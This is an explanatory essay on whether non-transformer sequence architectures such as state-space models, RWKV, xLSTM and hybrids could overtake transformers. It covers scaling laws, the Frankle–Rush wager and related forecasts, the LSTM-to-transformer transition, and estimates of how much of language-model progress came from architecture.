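# Have non-transformer sequence architectures threatened to leapfrog transformers at scale?

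## What would it mean to leapfrog the transformer?

The transformer is a type of neural network for processing sequences, especially text. "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it, and since 2018 nearly every leading language model has been a transformer. In *Advanced Natural Language Processing*, a course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, O'Connor (2025) still taught it as the core of all current major models.

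Since 2020, researchers have proposed successors to the transformer including linear attention, state-space models, RWKV and xLSTM. These all replace attention, the transformer's way of relating each word to the words before it, with a fixed-size memory that needs less computation. Other designs combine this kind of memory with some attention. Researchers introduced several of these designs with the claim that they would match or beat transformers as models grew. Whether any of them has threatened to do so depends largely on what "beat" means.

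### What a language model learns, and how developers measure it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, as course notes from Tufts University explain. To write text, the software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

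Pre-training is the long first phase in which developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of whichever token really came next. The measure of success is the pre-training loss, the average penalty for being surprised:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69. A loss of zero would require giving every correct token a probability of one, which no model can do because text is not fully predictable.

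Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation on training. Researchers call the regularities scaling laws, and a common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and α is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the rest shrinks. A new architecture can improve on an old one in two ways here, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

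A new design can lower A and leave α unchanged. It then performs like the old design given (A_old/A_new)^(1/α) times as much compute, a constant factor that researchers call the compute-equivalent gain. Because α is small, a modest difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. With an illustrative α of 0.05, cutting A by 5% is equivalent to using about 2.8 times the compute.

A new design can instead raise the exponent α. Suppose two designs tie at some small budget, and the new one has an exponent of 0.055 against the old one's 0.05. At R times that budget, the old design needs R^(0.055/0.05 − 1), or R^0.1, times as much compute to match the new one. That is no advantage at the small budget, where a university lab would run its comparison, and a factor of four at a budget a million times larger. A gain of this kind would be easy to miss in small experiments, but also easy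 to claim from them, since a slight error in the fitted exponent becomes a large predicted advantage when extrapolated far enough.

### Attention, caches and states

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. This is called full attention, and it lets a token draw directly on any earlier token, however far back.

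Attention needs n(n+1)/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens, so a thousand tokens take about half a million and a million tokens take about 500 billion. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a blog essay on what might follow the transformer, describes a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that no implementation can avoid this growth unless a foundational conjecture in complexity theory is false. The proof concerns softmax attention, so it doesn't apply to a rival architecture that computes something else.

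Attention also uses a lot of memory. When a model generates text, each attention layer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and the hardware rereads this store, called the KV cache, for every new token. In a model with 80 layers, each storing eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token at two bytes per number, the cache takes 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes, or about 328 kilobytes, per token. A text of a million tokens therefore needs about 328 gigabytes. Dubach's figure for a model of 70 billion parameters at that length is similar, at roughly 320 gigabytes, which is more than most single pieces of hardware hold.

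Instead of a cache, a recurrent network keeps a state, a fixed-size block of numbers, and at each token computes a new state from the old one and the new token. Processing the millionth token takes as much computation as processing the tenth. But everything the model will later need from a million tokens has to fit into the state, so an exact name or number from early in the text may be lost before the model needs it.

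A hybrid mixes attention layers with recurrent layers. *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a release post by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives the usual rationale: attention is good at recalling precise details from earlier in a text, and recurrent layers are efficient at tracking a situation that changes. The proportions vary. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models use three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and he finds that ratio more informative than the word "hybrid". The ratio determines how much memory a hybrid saves. If recurrent layers replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the 80-layer example, the cache would shrink from 328 gigabytes to about 82, plus a small fixed state. The cache would still grow with every token, and the remaining attention layers would still do quadratic work.

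### Three tests that are easy to confuse

Leapfrogging the transformer would mean using a new architecture to overtake the best transformers by a wide margin before rivals can copy it. An example of such a margin is the gain transformers brought over LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the recurrent design that led the field before 2017). Dubach quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting on another gain that big.

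People who say that a new architecture "beats transformers" may mean that it learns more from the same training compute. Testing this requires training both designs on the same data, with equally careful tuning, at several sizes, to see whether the advantage survives as the compute budget grows. Counting arithmetic operations isn't enough, because graphics processors run some operations much faster than others. Sasha Rush, a researcher then at Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, said in an interview with Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that it would be a real coincidence if the architecture that runs fastest on today's hardware were also the smartest one. His remark gives a reason to think that better designs exist but that their advantage would be hard to demonstrate on that hardware.

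Mamba, a state-space model, and StripedHyena, a mixed design, show how hard it can be to tell whether an architecture itself is at fault when it fails to catch on. The Interconnects newsletter article *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* recalls the excitement over both in December 2023 and attributes its fading to tricky implementations, weak open-source tools, trouble in training, and models that "fell over a bit when scaled up". Only the last is clearly a fault of the architecture, and a determined company could probably fix the others.

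The claim may instead be about the cost of running the model on long texts. A model with a fixed-size state is almost guaranteed to cost less to run once the text is long enough, but this doesn't mean it gives better answers. Lower costs can improve answers indirectly, because many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a developer whose tokens cost less can afford more of them. In March 2026, Ai2 wrote that the field still had no consensus on whether the benefits of hybrids justified the cost of scaling them up.

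Neither kind of advantage is enough to give one developer a lead. The developer must also keep the method to itself, or be so far ahead in making it work that others need a long time to catch up. An architecture published with code doesn't give its inventors a lead, however good it is. If every laboratory adopts a threefold gain in training efficiency within six months, the whole field advances, but the competitors stay in about the same order.

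If one developer can suddenly make a large architectural gain and keep it to itself, AI capability can jump, and forecasts that extend past trends will miss the jump. If such gains come in small steps that competitors soon copy, progress will look smooth from outside even while the architecture keeps changing.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

In 2022 Rush bet against Jonathan Frankle that the transformer would lose its lead. Rush described Frankle that year as a professor at Harvard, and Frankle later became chief AI scientist at the data company Databricks. A play-money prediction market on Manifold, *Is attention all you need?*, mirrors the wager. Its proposition is that at the start of 2027 a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language-processing tasks that have benchmarks.

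Rush explained his reasoning to Potts in October 2022. He had been impressed by S4, an early state-space model. He had also just prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and was rather gloomy to find that almost nothing about the core had changed. Code from 2017 would still look familiar. He wanted to believe that someone like Albert Gu, who worked on S4 in a lab with a relatively small budget, could come up with something radically new.

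He also expected to lose. He argued that training a very large model requires planning years ahead, so developers will avoid major changes even if a better architecture exists. He thought hardware makers might also build the transformer into their chips, which would make alternatives still harder to explore. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. A win for Frankle would therefore be weak evidence that nothing better exists.

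Frankle's reasoning is harder to document. According to an automatic summary of a podcast by redpointai, a venture capital firm's channel, he argued that good architectures are extremely hard to find and take roughly a generation to arrive, and he called the idea of a sudden replacement "ahistorical". The summary is not a reliable source for his exact words, but the position fits the side he took.

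The bettors seem to have left the meaning of "Transformer-like" mostly to their own later judgment. Rush's public repository for the wager's website, *transformers-bet* (srush, 2022), dates from 2 March 2022, and a June 2025 copy of its record shows no change after the following day. A trader on Manifold complained that the site contained no details. When Potts asked whether a diffusion model, which generates output by gradually removing noise, would count as a non-transformer, Rush replied that "we'd have to figure it out" and that he would have to talk to Frankle.

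The only ruling on what counts as a transformer is secondhand. A Manifold trader reports asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and being told that they count as long as the experts are transformers. There is no ruling on hybrids. When someone asked on the same page about Jamba, which combines attention layers with Mamba layers, another trader gave a conditional yes, but that trader has no say in the decision.

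The gap is serious because reasonable definitions can disagree about whether a hybrid is a transformer. Under the rules of a separate Manifold market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model is a transformer if it moves information between tokens mostly through attention layers, and linear attention counts as attention. A model with three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer is therefore a transformer, since all of those layers qualify. If linear attention didn't count, the same model would fail the test because only a quarter of its layers would qualify.

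Frankle and Rush would probably let a hybrid count as transformer-like. The term is loose, Rush's reported ruling on experts was generous to Frankle, and Potts teased Rush in 2022 that he might lose the bet by being overly generous. If so, a hybrid such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could top every benchmark on New Year's Day and Frankle would still win. The bettors may also not know the architecture of the model they are judging, because several leading developers no longer publish theirs, a problem neither man had much reason to worry about in early 2022.

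### What the forecasts are worth

The wager was still open in early October 2026, with less than three months left. Public forecasts of its outcome differ surprisingly widely.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred and elifland asked nearly the same question for the same date in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*. The community forecast was 72% in October 2024 (13 forecasters), 90% at some point between February and September 2025 (16 forecasters), and 98% by early November 2025 (20 forecasters). Manifold's market on the wager itself was at 56% on 17 August 2025 and 64% on 19 April 2026, with 129 traders.

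The Manifold and Metaculus figures come from different dates, but that can explain little of the gap between them. Manifold's price in August 2025 was already about 34 points below the Metaculus forecast from around that time, and its price in April 2026 was 34 points below the Metaculus forecast from November 2025.

Unclear terms are the most obvious explanation for disagreement between Manifold and Metaculus, and a plausible one. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* defined its terms carefully. A recognisable transformer with modifications counts as a transformer, only a change as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers counts against it, and a result too close to call is decided in the transformer's favour. The forecast was 97% on 14 December 2025. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state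 of the art* (2020), which asked about December 2025, was at 94% in early November 2025, with 66 forecasters. The two sites can therefore agree closely, but both questions were within weeks of ending, when almost anyone can see the answer.

A better comparison is a market with clear terms and a distant deadline. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* defines in detail which components and modifications make an architecture "transformer-like", and in September 2025 it stood at only 63%, about the same as the vaguely worded wager. This suggests that Manifold's traders discount distant near-certainties whether or not the wording is clear, though the evidence is thin, with ten traders and a single person as judge. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* suggests otherwise. In April 2026 it had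 six traders and gave a 15% chance of a loss, or about 85% for the transformer.

Suppose a Manifold trader in April 2026 agreed with Metaculus that something plainly unlike a transformer had a 2% chance of taking the lead. To justify a price of 64%, that trader would also have to see about a 34% chance of an adverse ruling. This could come from an even chance that a hybrid leads most benchmarks and a two-in-three chance that Frankle and Rush then rule that it isn't a transformer. The two-in-three chance looks much too high, given how Rush has ruled so far. A trader who wasn't worried about such a ruling could have bought at 64% and expected to gain about half the stake in eight and a half months. Few did, probably more because people care little about correcting a play-money market than because of their views on hybrids.

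The 98% is also somewhat suspect. It comes from twenty people, and the "key factors" on the Metaculus page include the statement that PaLM and Megatron "currently" lead on performance, which was true around 2022. Not every change of mind reflects a view about architectures, either. One Manifold trader sold a position against the transformer because they thought research was turning from new architectures to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results.

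Unclear terms explain some of the gap, but probably less than half. The change in the odds over time is more informative than either number. Between 2024 and April 2026, hybrids became more common (Ai2's post lists Samba, Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5), while the odds on the transformer rose on both sites. They rose partly because the deadline was getting closer. But if forecasters had expected the bettors to count hybrids as a defeat for the transformer, the spread of hybrids should have pushed the odds down.

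All of these questions are about which architecture leads, but a leapfrog also depends on how far ahead it is. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* comes closer, since it requires a design meaningfully different from the standard transformer and a model significantly better than earlier ones by the end of 2026. The design can be a significant fusion of a transformer with other components, but not another mixture-of-experts. The market stood at 27% on 19 April 2026, in light trading.

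## How did the transformer displace the LSTM?

The transformer overtook the LSTM in language modelling between 2017 and 2019. The change was large, but whether it was also sudden depends on the measure.

### How an LSTM remembers

Training a recurrent network involves calculating how much each parameter contributed to a wrong prediction, by passing an error signal back through the state updates one token at a time. In early recurrent networks, each step back multiplied the signal by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, only about 0.003% of the signal remains after 100 steps, so the network can hardly learn that one word depends on another a hundred words earlier.

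Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, addressed this with a memory cell whose content carries over from step to step, with new content added to it. In its later standard form the update is

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × z(t)

h(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

Here c is the cell state, and z is new content that the network computes from the current token and its own previous output. For each token, the network also computes the gates f, i and o, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much old content stays, the input gate i sets how much new content enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network as the output h.

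An LSTM cell keeps its content unchanged while the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). A cell could therefore record that a quotation has opened, hold that information for several sentences, and clear it at the closing mark. The 1997 LSTM had no forget gate, but it could already learn dependencies across more than 1,000 steps.

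The LSTM proved hard to improve by small changes. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, tested eight variants on speech, handwriting and music in 5,400 runs and found none significantly better than the standard version. An observer in 2015 could reasonably have concluded that recurrent architectures had matured. The transformer, a much better architecture that was not a variant of the LSTM, appeared about two years later.

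### Slow training and a small memory

An LSTM's gates for token 1,000 depend on its output at token 999, which depends on its output at token 998, and so on back to the start. A processor therefore has to work through the tokens in order, even in training, when the whole text is available in advance. Graphics processors get their speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once, and one step of one text provides far too little work to use that capacity. Developers can use more of it by training on many texts at once. But as *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) pointed out, memory limits how many texts fit, which matters most when the texts are long.

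In training, a transformer layer computes the queries, keys and values of all tokens at once, and a mask blocks attention to later tokens so that no prediction uses the token being predicted. A recurrent layer, such as an LSTM's, needs on the order of n sequential operations for a text of n tokens, while an attention layer needs a fixed number regardless of length. Attention also connects distant tokens directly. In an LSTM, information from the first token reaches the thousandth only through 999 updates, any of which may damage it.

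The gain in parallelism applies only to training. When a transformer writes text, it too must finish one token before starting the next.

At the time, attention also needed less arithmetic than recurrence. Vaswani and colleagues roughly estimated that, for n tokens and a layer of width d, attention takes about n² × d operations and recurrence about n × d². For a sentence of 50 tokens and a width of 512, that is 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for recurrence. Attention needs more operations only when the number of tokens exceeds the layer's width. The quadratic growth in computation that motivates the transformer's rivals today was therefore not a disadvantage on the sentences where the transformer first outperformed recurrent models.

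The LSTM's other handicap is its small memory. Each cell holds one number, so a layer of 1,024 cells carries only 1,024 numbers forward. A standard attention layer of the same width keeps 2,048 numbers for every token, or about two million after a thousand tokens. In *xLSTM*, Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) found that LSTMs predict rare words badly, which they attributed to limited storage, and struggle to replace a stored item when a better match comes along. These researchers, who include Hochreiter, were presenting a redesigned LSTM as the cure, so they had a reason to stress the old one's faults. But other researchers, with no such design to promote, had found much the same weakness in 2020.

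### From an added part to the whole design

Attention entered language processing as an addition to recurrent networks. In the translation systems of 2014, one recurrent network read the source sentence and passed its final state to a second network, which wrote the translation. That state had to hold all the information the second network received about the source. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio removed this limit that year by letting the second network use the first network's states for every source word, with weights that changed for each word it wrote.

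*Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported a large gain from attention in translation between English and German, 5.0 BLEU over comparable systems without it. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its word sequences overlap with those of human translations.

By 2017 several groups were trying to eliminate the LSTM's sequential computation. ByteNet and ConvS2S replaced recurrence with convolutions, which process all positions in parallel but combine only neighbouring words in each layer, so they need several layers to combine distant words. Jakob Uszkoreit, at Google, proposed replacing the recurrent network with attention. He and seven co-authors published the resulting architecture, the transformer, in June 2017.

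"Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks. The table gives the paper's figures for the main systems. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, which usually improves the score but multiplies the computation required.

| System | Type | English–German BLEU | Training cost (operations) | English–French BLEU | Training cost (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
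| GNMT + RL | recurrent | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| MoE | recurrent, with experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | convolutional | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | convolutional | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | attention | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

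On English–German, even the base transformer beat the best earlier ensemble, with about one twenty-third of the training compute. On English–French, the base model used less than a thirtieth of the recurrent systems' training compute but scored below them, and only the big model took the lead. The paper gives two scores for the big model on French, 41.8 in the abstract and table and 41.0 in the text. Either beats every earlier single model, but 41.0 would fall just short of the best ensemble.

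Vaswani and colleagues calculated the training compute figures by multiplying training time by the number of processors and by an estimate of each processor's sustained speed, not by counting the arithmetic each model performed. The figure for a recurrent model that left its processors half idle therefore includes the idle half. That is the right measure for a developer with a budget, but it means that part of the transformer's advantage was a better fit to the hardware.

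The transformer also worked on other tasks with little adjustment. Vaswani and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on only 40,000 sentences to parse English into grammatical trees, and it scored 91.3 on the standard measure. An earlier recurrent sequence-to-sequence model trained on the same data had scored 88.3, while a specialised recurrent parser scored 91.7.

Transformers next spread to language modelling. In June 2018 OpenAI published GPT, a transformer that it trained to predict the next token of ordinary text and then adapted to particular tasks. Google followed in October with BERT, which learned by filling in hidden words and could use the text on both sides of each gap. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI had already trained an LSTM to predict text as preparation for other tasks in 2017, and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. Radford was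 also first author on the GPT paper, which continued this work with a transformer instead of an LSTM.

By January 2020, transformers had replaced LSTMs at the top of the field. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) named five models as the state of the art, all of them transformers: GPT, BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and T5.

### Where the LSTM fell behind

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs and compared them with transformers by number of parameters. Both designs learned from the same 23 billion or so tokens of web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as the transformers did. But their predictions stopped improving within the first 100 tokens, or about 70 words, while the transformers' kept improving through the whole stretch.

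The comparison is between models of the same size, so faster training on graphics processors can't explain this gap. The LSTMs made worse use of earlier text. Uneven effort is an unlikely explanation. Four people developed the transformer code and one contributed the LSTM experiments, but poor tuning would probably have hurt the LSTMs from the first tokens onward, and they kept up with the transformers on those tokens.

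The plateau is surprising given the 1997 result, in which LSTMs bridged gaps of more than 1,000 steps. The likely explanation is that those early tasks required the network to remember very little for a long time, whereas ordinary text keeps introducing names, topics and phrases that may matter later, and an LSTM has too few cells to store them all.

The result also shows how testing on short texts can hide an architecture's advantage. Suppose an LSTM matches a transformer on the first 100 tokens, but its loss is 0.3 higher on every later token. Over 1,024 tokens, its average loss is 0.27 higher, which is a very large gap by the standards of scaling laws. A researcher who tested both designs only on 100-token texts would have found no difference.

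Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger transformers gained more from each additional stretch of context, which suggests that the LSTM's disadvantage would grow with model size. This fits a later finding in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain was already several-fold in very small models and grew with compute.

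### Was it a leapfrog?

The gain was visible at small scale from the start. The base transformer had 65 million parameters and trained in twelve hours on one machine with eight GPUs, so many university groups could have checked the English–German result directly. The early experiments couldn't show how much larger the advantage would become.

Google didn't keep the design secret, either. Vaswani and colleagues published the full architecture, their training settings and the code. OpenAI released GPT twelve months later, so it must have had working transformers some time before that. Google therefore had the transformer to itself for well under a year after publication, and possibly only for as long as a competent team needed to run the code.

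In translation, the transformer seems to have somewhat sped up an already fast rise in benchmark scores, rather than caused a sudden jump. Three of Google's English–German systems make an unusually clean comparison because they took almost the same compute to train. GNMT scored 24.6 BLEU in September 2016, the recurrent mixture-of-experts system scored 26.0 in January 2017, and the big transformer scored 28.4 in June. Scores therefore rose by roughly 0.36 points a month, then 0.47. Three results are limited evidence, and a point of BLEU is probably harder to gain as scores rise. Scores on tests of language understanding also rose quickly in 2018 and 2019, but GPT and BERT changed the training method and the amount of text along with the architecture, so those scores are weak evidence about the architecture alone.

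The argument for a discontinuity is based on the change in technique. LSTMs had existed for twenty years, and a systematic search through variants had found nothing better. Then a design without recurrence beat the best single LSTM system by 2.4 points with about the same training compute, and within three years every model on Kaplan and colleagues' list used it. If the advantage also grew with compute, the field had moved to a steeper scaling curve, and someone extrapolating from LSTMs in 2016 would have badly underestimated the language models of 2020.

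But much of the improvement had arrived earlier and in pieces. Recurrent translation systems had already used attention for almost three years. Luong and colleagues gained 5.0 points by adding it, more than the 2.4 that Google later gained by dropping recurrence, though the test sets differ, so the comparison is rough. Other groups were already working on parallel training with convolutions. LSTMs also remained in use outside language for years. Pöppel and colleagues list their use in OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and in a 2022 system for controlling the magnets of a fusion reactor.

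The transformer is better described as a real break in technique that led to a fast but continuous takeover. It changed the scaling behaviour, but the largest effects appeared only as developers spent more on training, and by then everyone had the design. No developer leapfrogged the others, though Google might have if it had kept the method secret. At least one serious rival approach was well behind: ConvS2S, published a month earlier, scored about two BLEU points lower than the base transformer on English–German translation and used nearly three times the training compute. How long Google's lead would have lasted is guesswork, since most of the ingredients were public.

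### What a successor would have to share

To displace the transformer as the transformer displaced the LSTM, a successor would need to train in parallel on the hardware that developers already own. The LSTM's cells were useful, but each step depended on the one before it, which left too much of each processor idle. The successor would also have to use distant text at least as well as attention does. Developers can check this by plotting its loss by position over long passages, because an average over short passages can hide poor use of distant text, the weakness that led to the LSTM's displacement.

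A challenger to the transformer should show an advantage in small experiments, and that advantage should at least hold steady as models grow. If an architecture has only tied at every size tested, believing it will win at larger ones takes more faith than the transformer ever required. A challenger should also work on several kinds of task without much tuning, as the transformer did with parsing.

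In 2017 a laboratory could test the transformer at close to the leading scale with a few days of training on one machine, so it lost little if the design failed. That advantage has largely gone, because developers would now have to risk a far more expensive training run to test a successor at a comparable scale.

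## How much of the progress in language models has come from architecture?

The move from LSTMs to transformers was the largest architectural gain in language modelling since 2012, and later changes to the transformer have added much less. Researchers who have tried to measure this mostly agree, but their estimates of the transformer's gain range from about sevenfold to several hundredfold, largely because they compare models at different scales.

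### A gain that depends on the budget

Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of the compute budget. If the old design reaches a certain loss with compute C, and the new design reaches the same loss with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at C. A threefold gain at one budget holds at other budgets only if f is constant.

Scaling laws show when it is constant. Suppose the old design's loss is E + A × C^(−α) and the new design's is E + B × C^(−β). Equating the two losses and solving for f gives

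f(C) = (A/B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The gain is constant only if the exponents are equal, because C then cancels out. If β is larger than α, the gain falls below 1 at small enough budgets, so the new design looks worse than the old one at those budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to small models that they trained on web text. With C counted in arithmetic operations, they found

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

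Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

To reach a loss of 5.3, each design has to bring its second term down to 3.4. That takes (39.7/3.4)^(1/0.067) operations for the LSTM and (86.2/3.4)^(1/0.093) for the transformer. The table gives the results for this loss and two lower ones.

| Loss | Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.25 × 10^15 | 8.51 × 10^15 | 6.8 |
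| 4.4 | 3.41 × 10^16 | 8.38 × 10^17 | 25 |
| 3.0 | 2.33 × 10^20 | 1.76 × 10^23 | about 750 |

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The paper's figures are slightly higher, at 7.9 for a loss of 5.3 and 29 for a lower loss, presumably because the published coefficients are rounded. The last row is an extrapolation, since no model in this experiment was close to that size.

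The answer also depends on which model's compute budget is held fixed. On these curves, an LSTM would need about 3,200 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^22 operations, while a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10^22 operations using about 1/340 of the compute. The first ratio is larger because it compares the designs at a much lower loss, where the gap is wider.

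### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used published results instead of a controlled experiment in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 400 language models that had been tested on Wikipedia text or the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection, and found enough information on 231 of them. They fitted a scaling law in which loss depends on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the year of publication. They assumed that every parameter and every token becomes more effective by a constant percentage each year. Their estimate of yearly progress therefore includes any improvement that growth in models and datasets doesn't explain.

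By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. (Gundlach and colleagues date the figure to 2012–2023, the period the data cover.) Training budgets grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, so better methods supplied roughly two fifths of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

In a separate fit, Ho and colleagues let the transformer lower the reducible part of the loss by a fixed proportion. They estimated a reduction of 4.6%, equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). On a log scale, they credited the transformer with about 20% of the 22,000-fold gain from better methods, or nearly two years of progress. Its share of total progress is about 8% when growth in compute is also counted.

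This way of modelling the transformer can capture little of any gain that depends on scale. The estimate rises only from 6.6 at 10^22 operations to 7.2 at 10^25, because a fixed proportional cut in loss doesn't change the exponent. If the transformer's advantage grew with more compute, much of that growth would probably appear in the fit as yearly progress by the whole field. Ho and colleagues also tried models with changing exponents and found that they fitted about as well, so the data can't settle the question.

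Ho and colleagues acknowledged that no pair of models in their dataset showed a gain of even 10,000, and they warned that the extrapolation to 22,000 ignores scale-dependence. The published conference version gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months for the halving time, so the total gain could be almost anything from modest to absurdly large.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a different problem. The fit assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good methods, but some have better ones, and each laboratory chooses how much data to use after seeing how well its methods work. If laboratories with better methods use less data because they can get good results without more, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates yearly progress. If the best laboratories also have the largest datasets,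 the error goes the other way.

Whitfill thinks Ho and colleagues' estimate may be more likely to overstate progress than understate it. In controlled experiments, the exponent that describes how loss falls with data is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so a first pass suggests that the rate is about nine times too high. Correcting the annual growth rate by that factor across the entire estimate would reduce the 22,000 to about 3, which can't be right if the transformer alone was worth more than that. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference in exponents to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill says it could have many causes. Whitfill's note is more useful for its recommendation to run experiments that vary the method directly.

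### Training LSTMs and transformers side by side

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments in about three days on eight graphics processors. They trained three families of models on the same web text: one-layer LSTMs, transformers with modern components, and "retro" transformers with several components restored to roughly their 2017 form. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. The researchers searched separately for each family's best learning rate, the size of the adjustments a model makes during training.

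The retro transformer's scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067. So almost all of the improvement in scaling came with the transformer itself, and later refinements mostly shifted the curve by a constant.

They also measured individual refinements by replacing one component at a time in a 3.6-million-parameter transformer. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalisation step from after each layer to before it. This step keeps the network's numbers in a stable range. A better optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain. A newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44, a newer activation function gave 1.17, and changes to the learning-rate schedule gave less than 1.05.

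These gains don't multiply. The individual results imply a combined gain of 3.55x for the four changes that separate the retro transformer from the modern one, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 1.33x. Developers tune components to work together, so the others work less well when someone swaps out just one, which makes each component look more valuable than it is. A developer who multiplies the gains from several published papers will expect far too much.

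Narang and colleagues at Google had reached a similar conclusion in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They reimplemented many published changes to the transformer in a shared codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve it.

In very small models, all the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the transformer itself, together produce the 7.9-fold gain at a loss of 5.3. They multiply this by estimates from other work for mixture-of-experts (about 2), better datasets (about 3) and better tokenisers, which split text into tokens (about 1.6). The total is about 76, and the estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times larger.

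Extrapolating the curves closes most of the gap. At the compute available in 2017, an LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much compute as a transformer. At a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, representing 2023, it would have needed 352 times as much. The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training data, not in architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most additional compute on larger models, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the amount of training data should grow about as fast as the model. That correction gives another 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 budget. The changes that help equally at all scales give a further 2.6-fold gain, and multiplying the three factors gives a total of about 3,360.

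The transformer accounts for 72% of this total on a logarithmic scale, compared with 20% in Ho and colleagues' estimate. Assuming the same million-fold growth in compute as before, its share of all progress is roughly a quarter instead of 8%. By either estimate, developers gained more from using more compute than from better architecture. But the two causes are hard to separate here, because the added compute made the architecture so valuable.

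### How far to trust the extrapolation

In the abstract of an earlier version, for ICML 2026, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. The share they attribute to scale-dependent changes stayed near 90%. In general, their ranking of causes is probably fairly robust, but their multiples probably aren't.

The multiples are fragile because they depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments used perhaps 2 × 10^17 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 operations to its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to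 2.16 million.

The fitted exponents have margins of error of at most 0.001, but the LSTMs may not have been as good as they could have been. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and almost no time doing the same for LSTMs. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than single-layer ones at every size tested, so the use of a single layer is a smaller concern than it looks. That result is still little evidence about the large, deep LSTMs that a well-funded laboratory might have built by 2023. During training, the error signal also reached back only 32 tokens in the LSTMs, which must have limited what they learned about distant text. Better settings could narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

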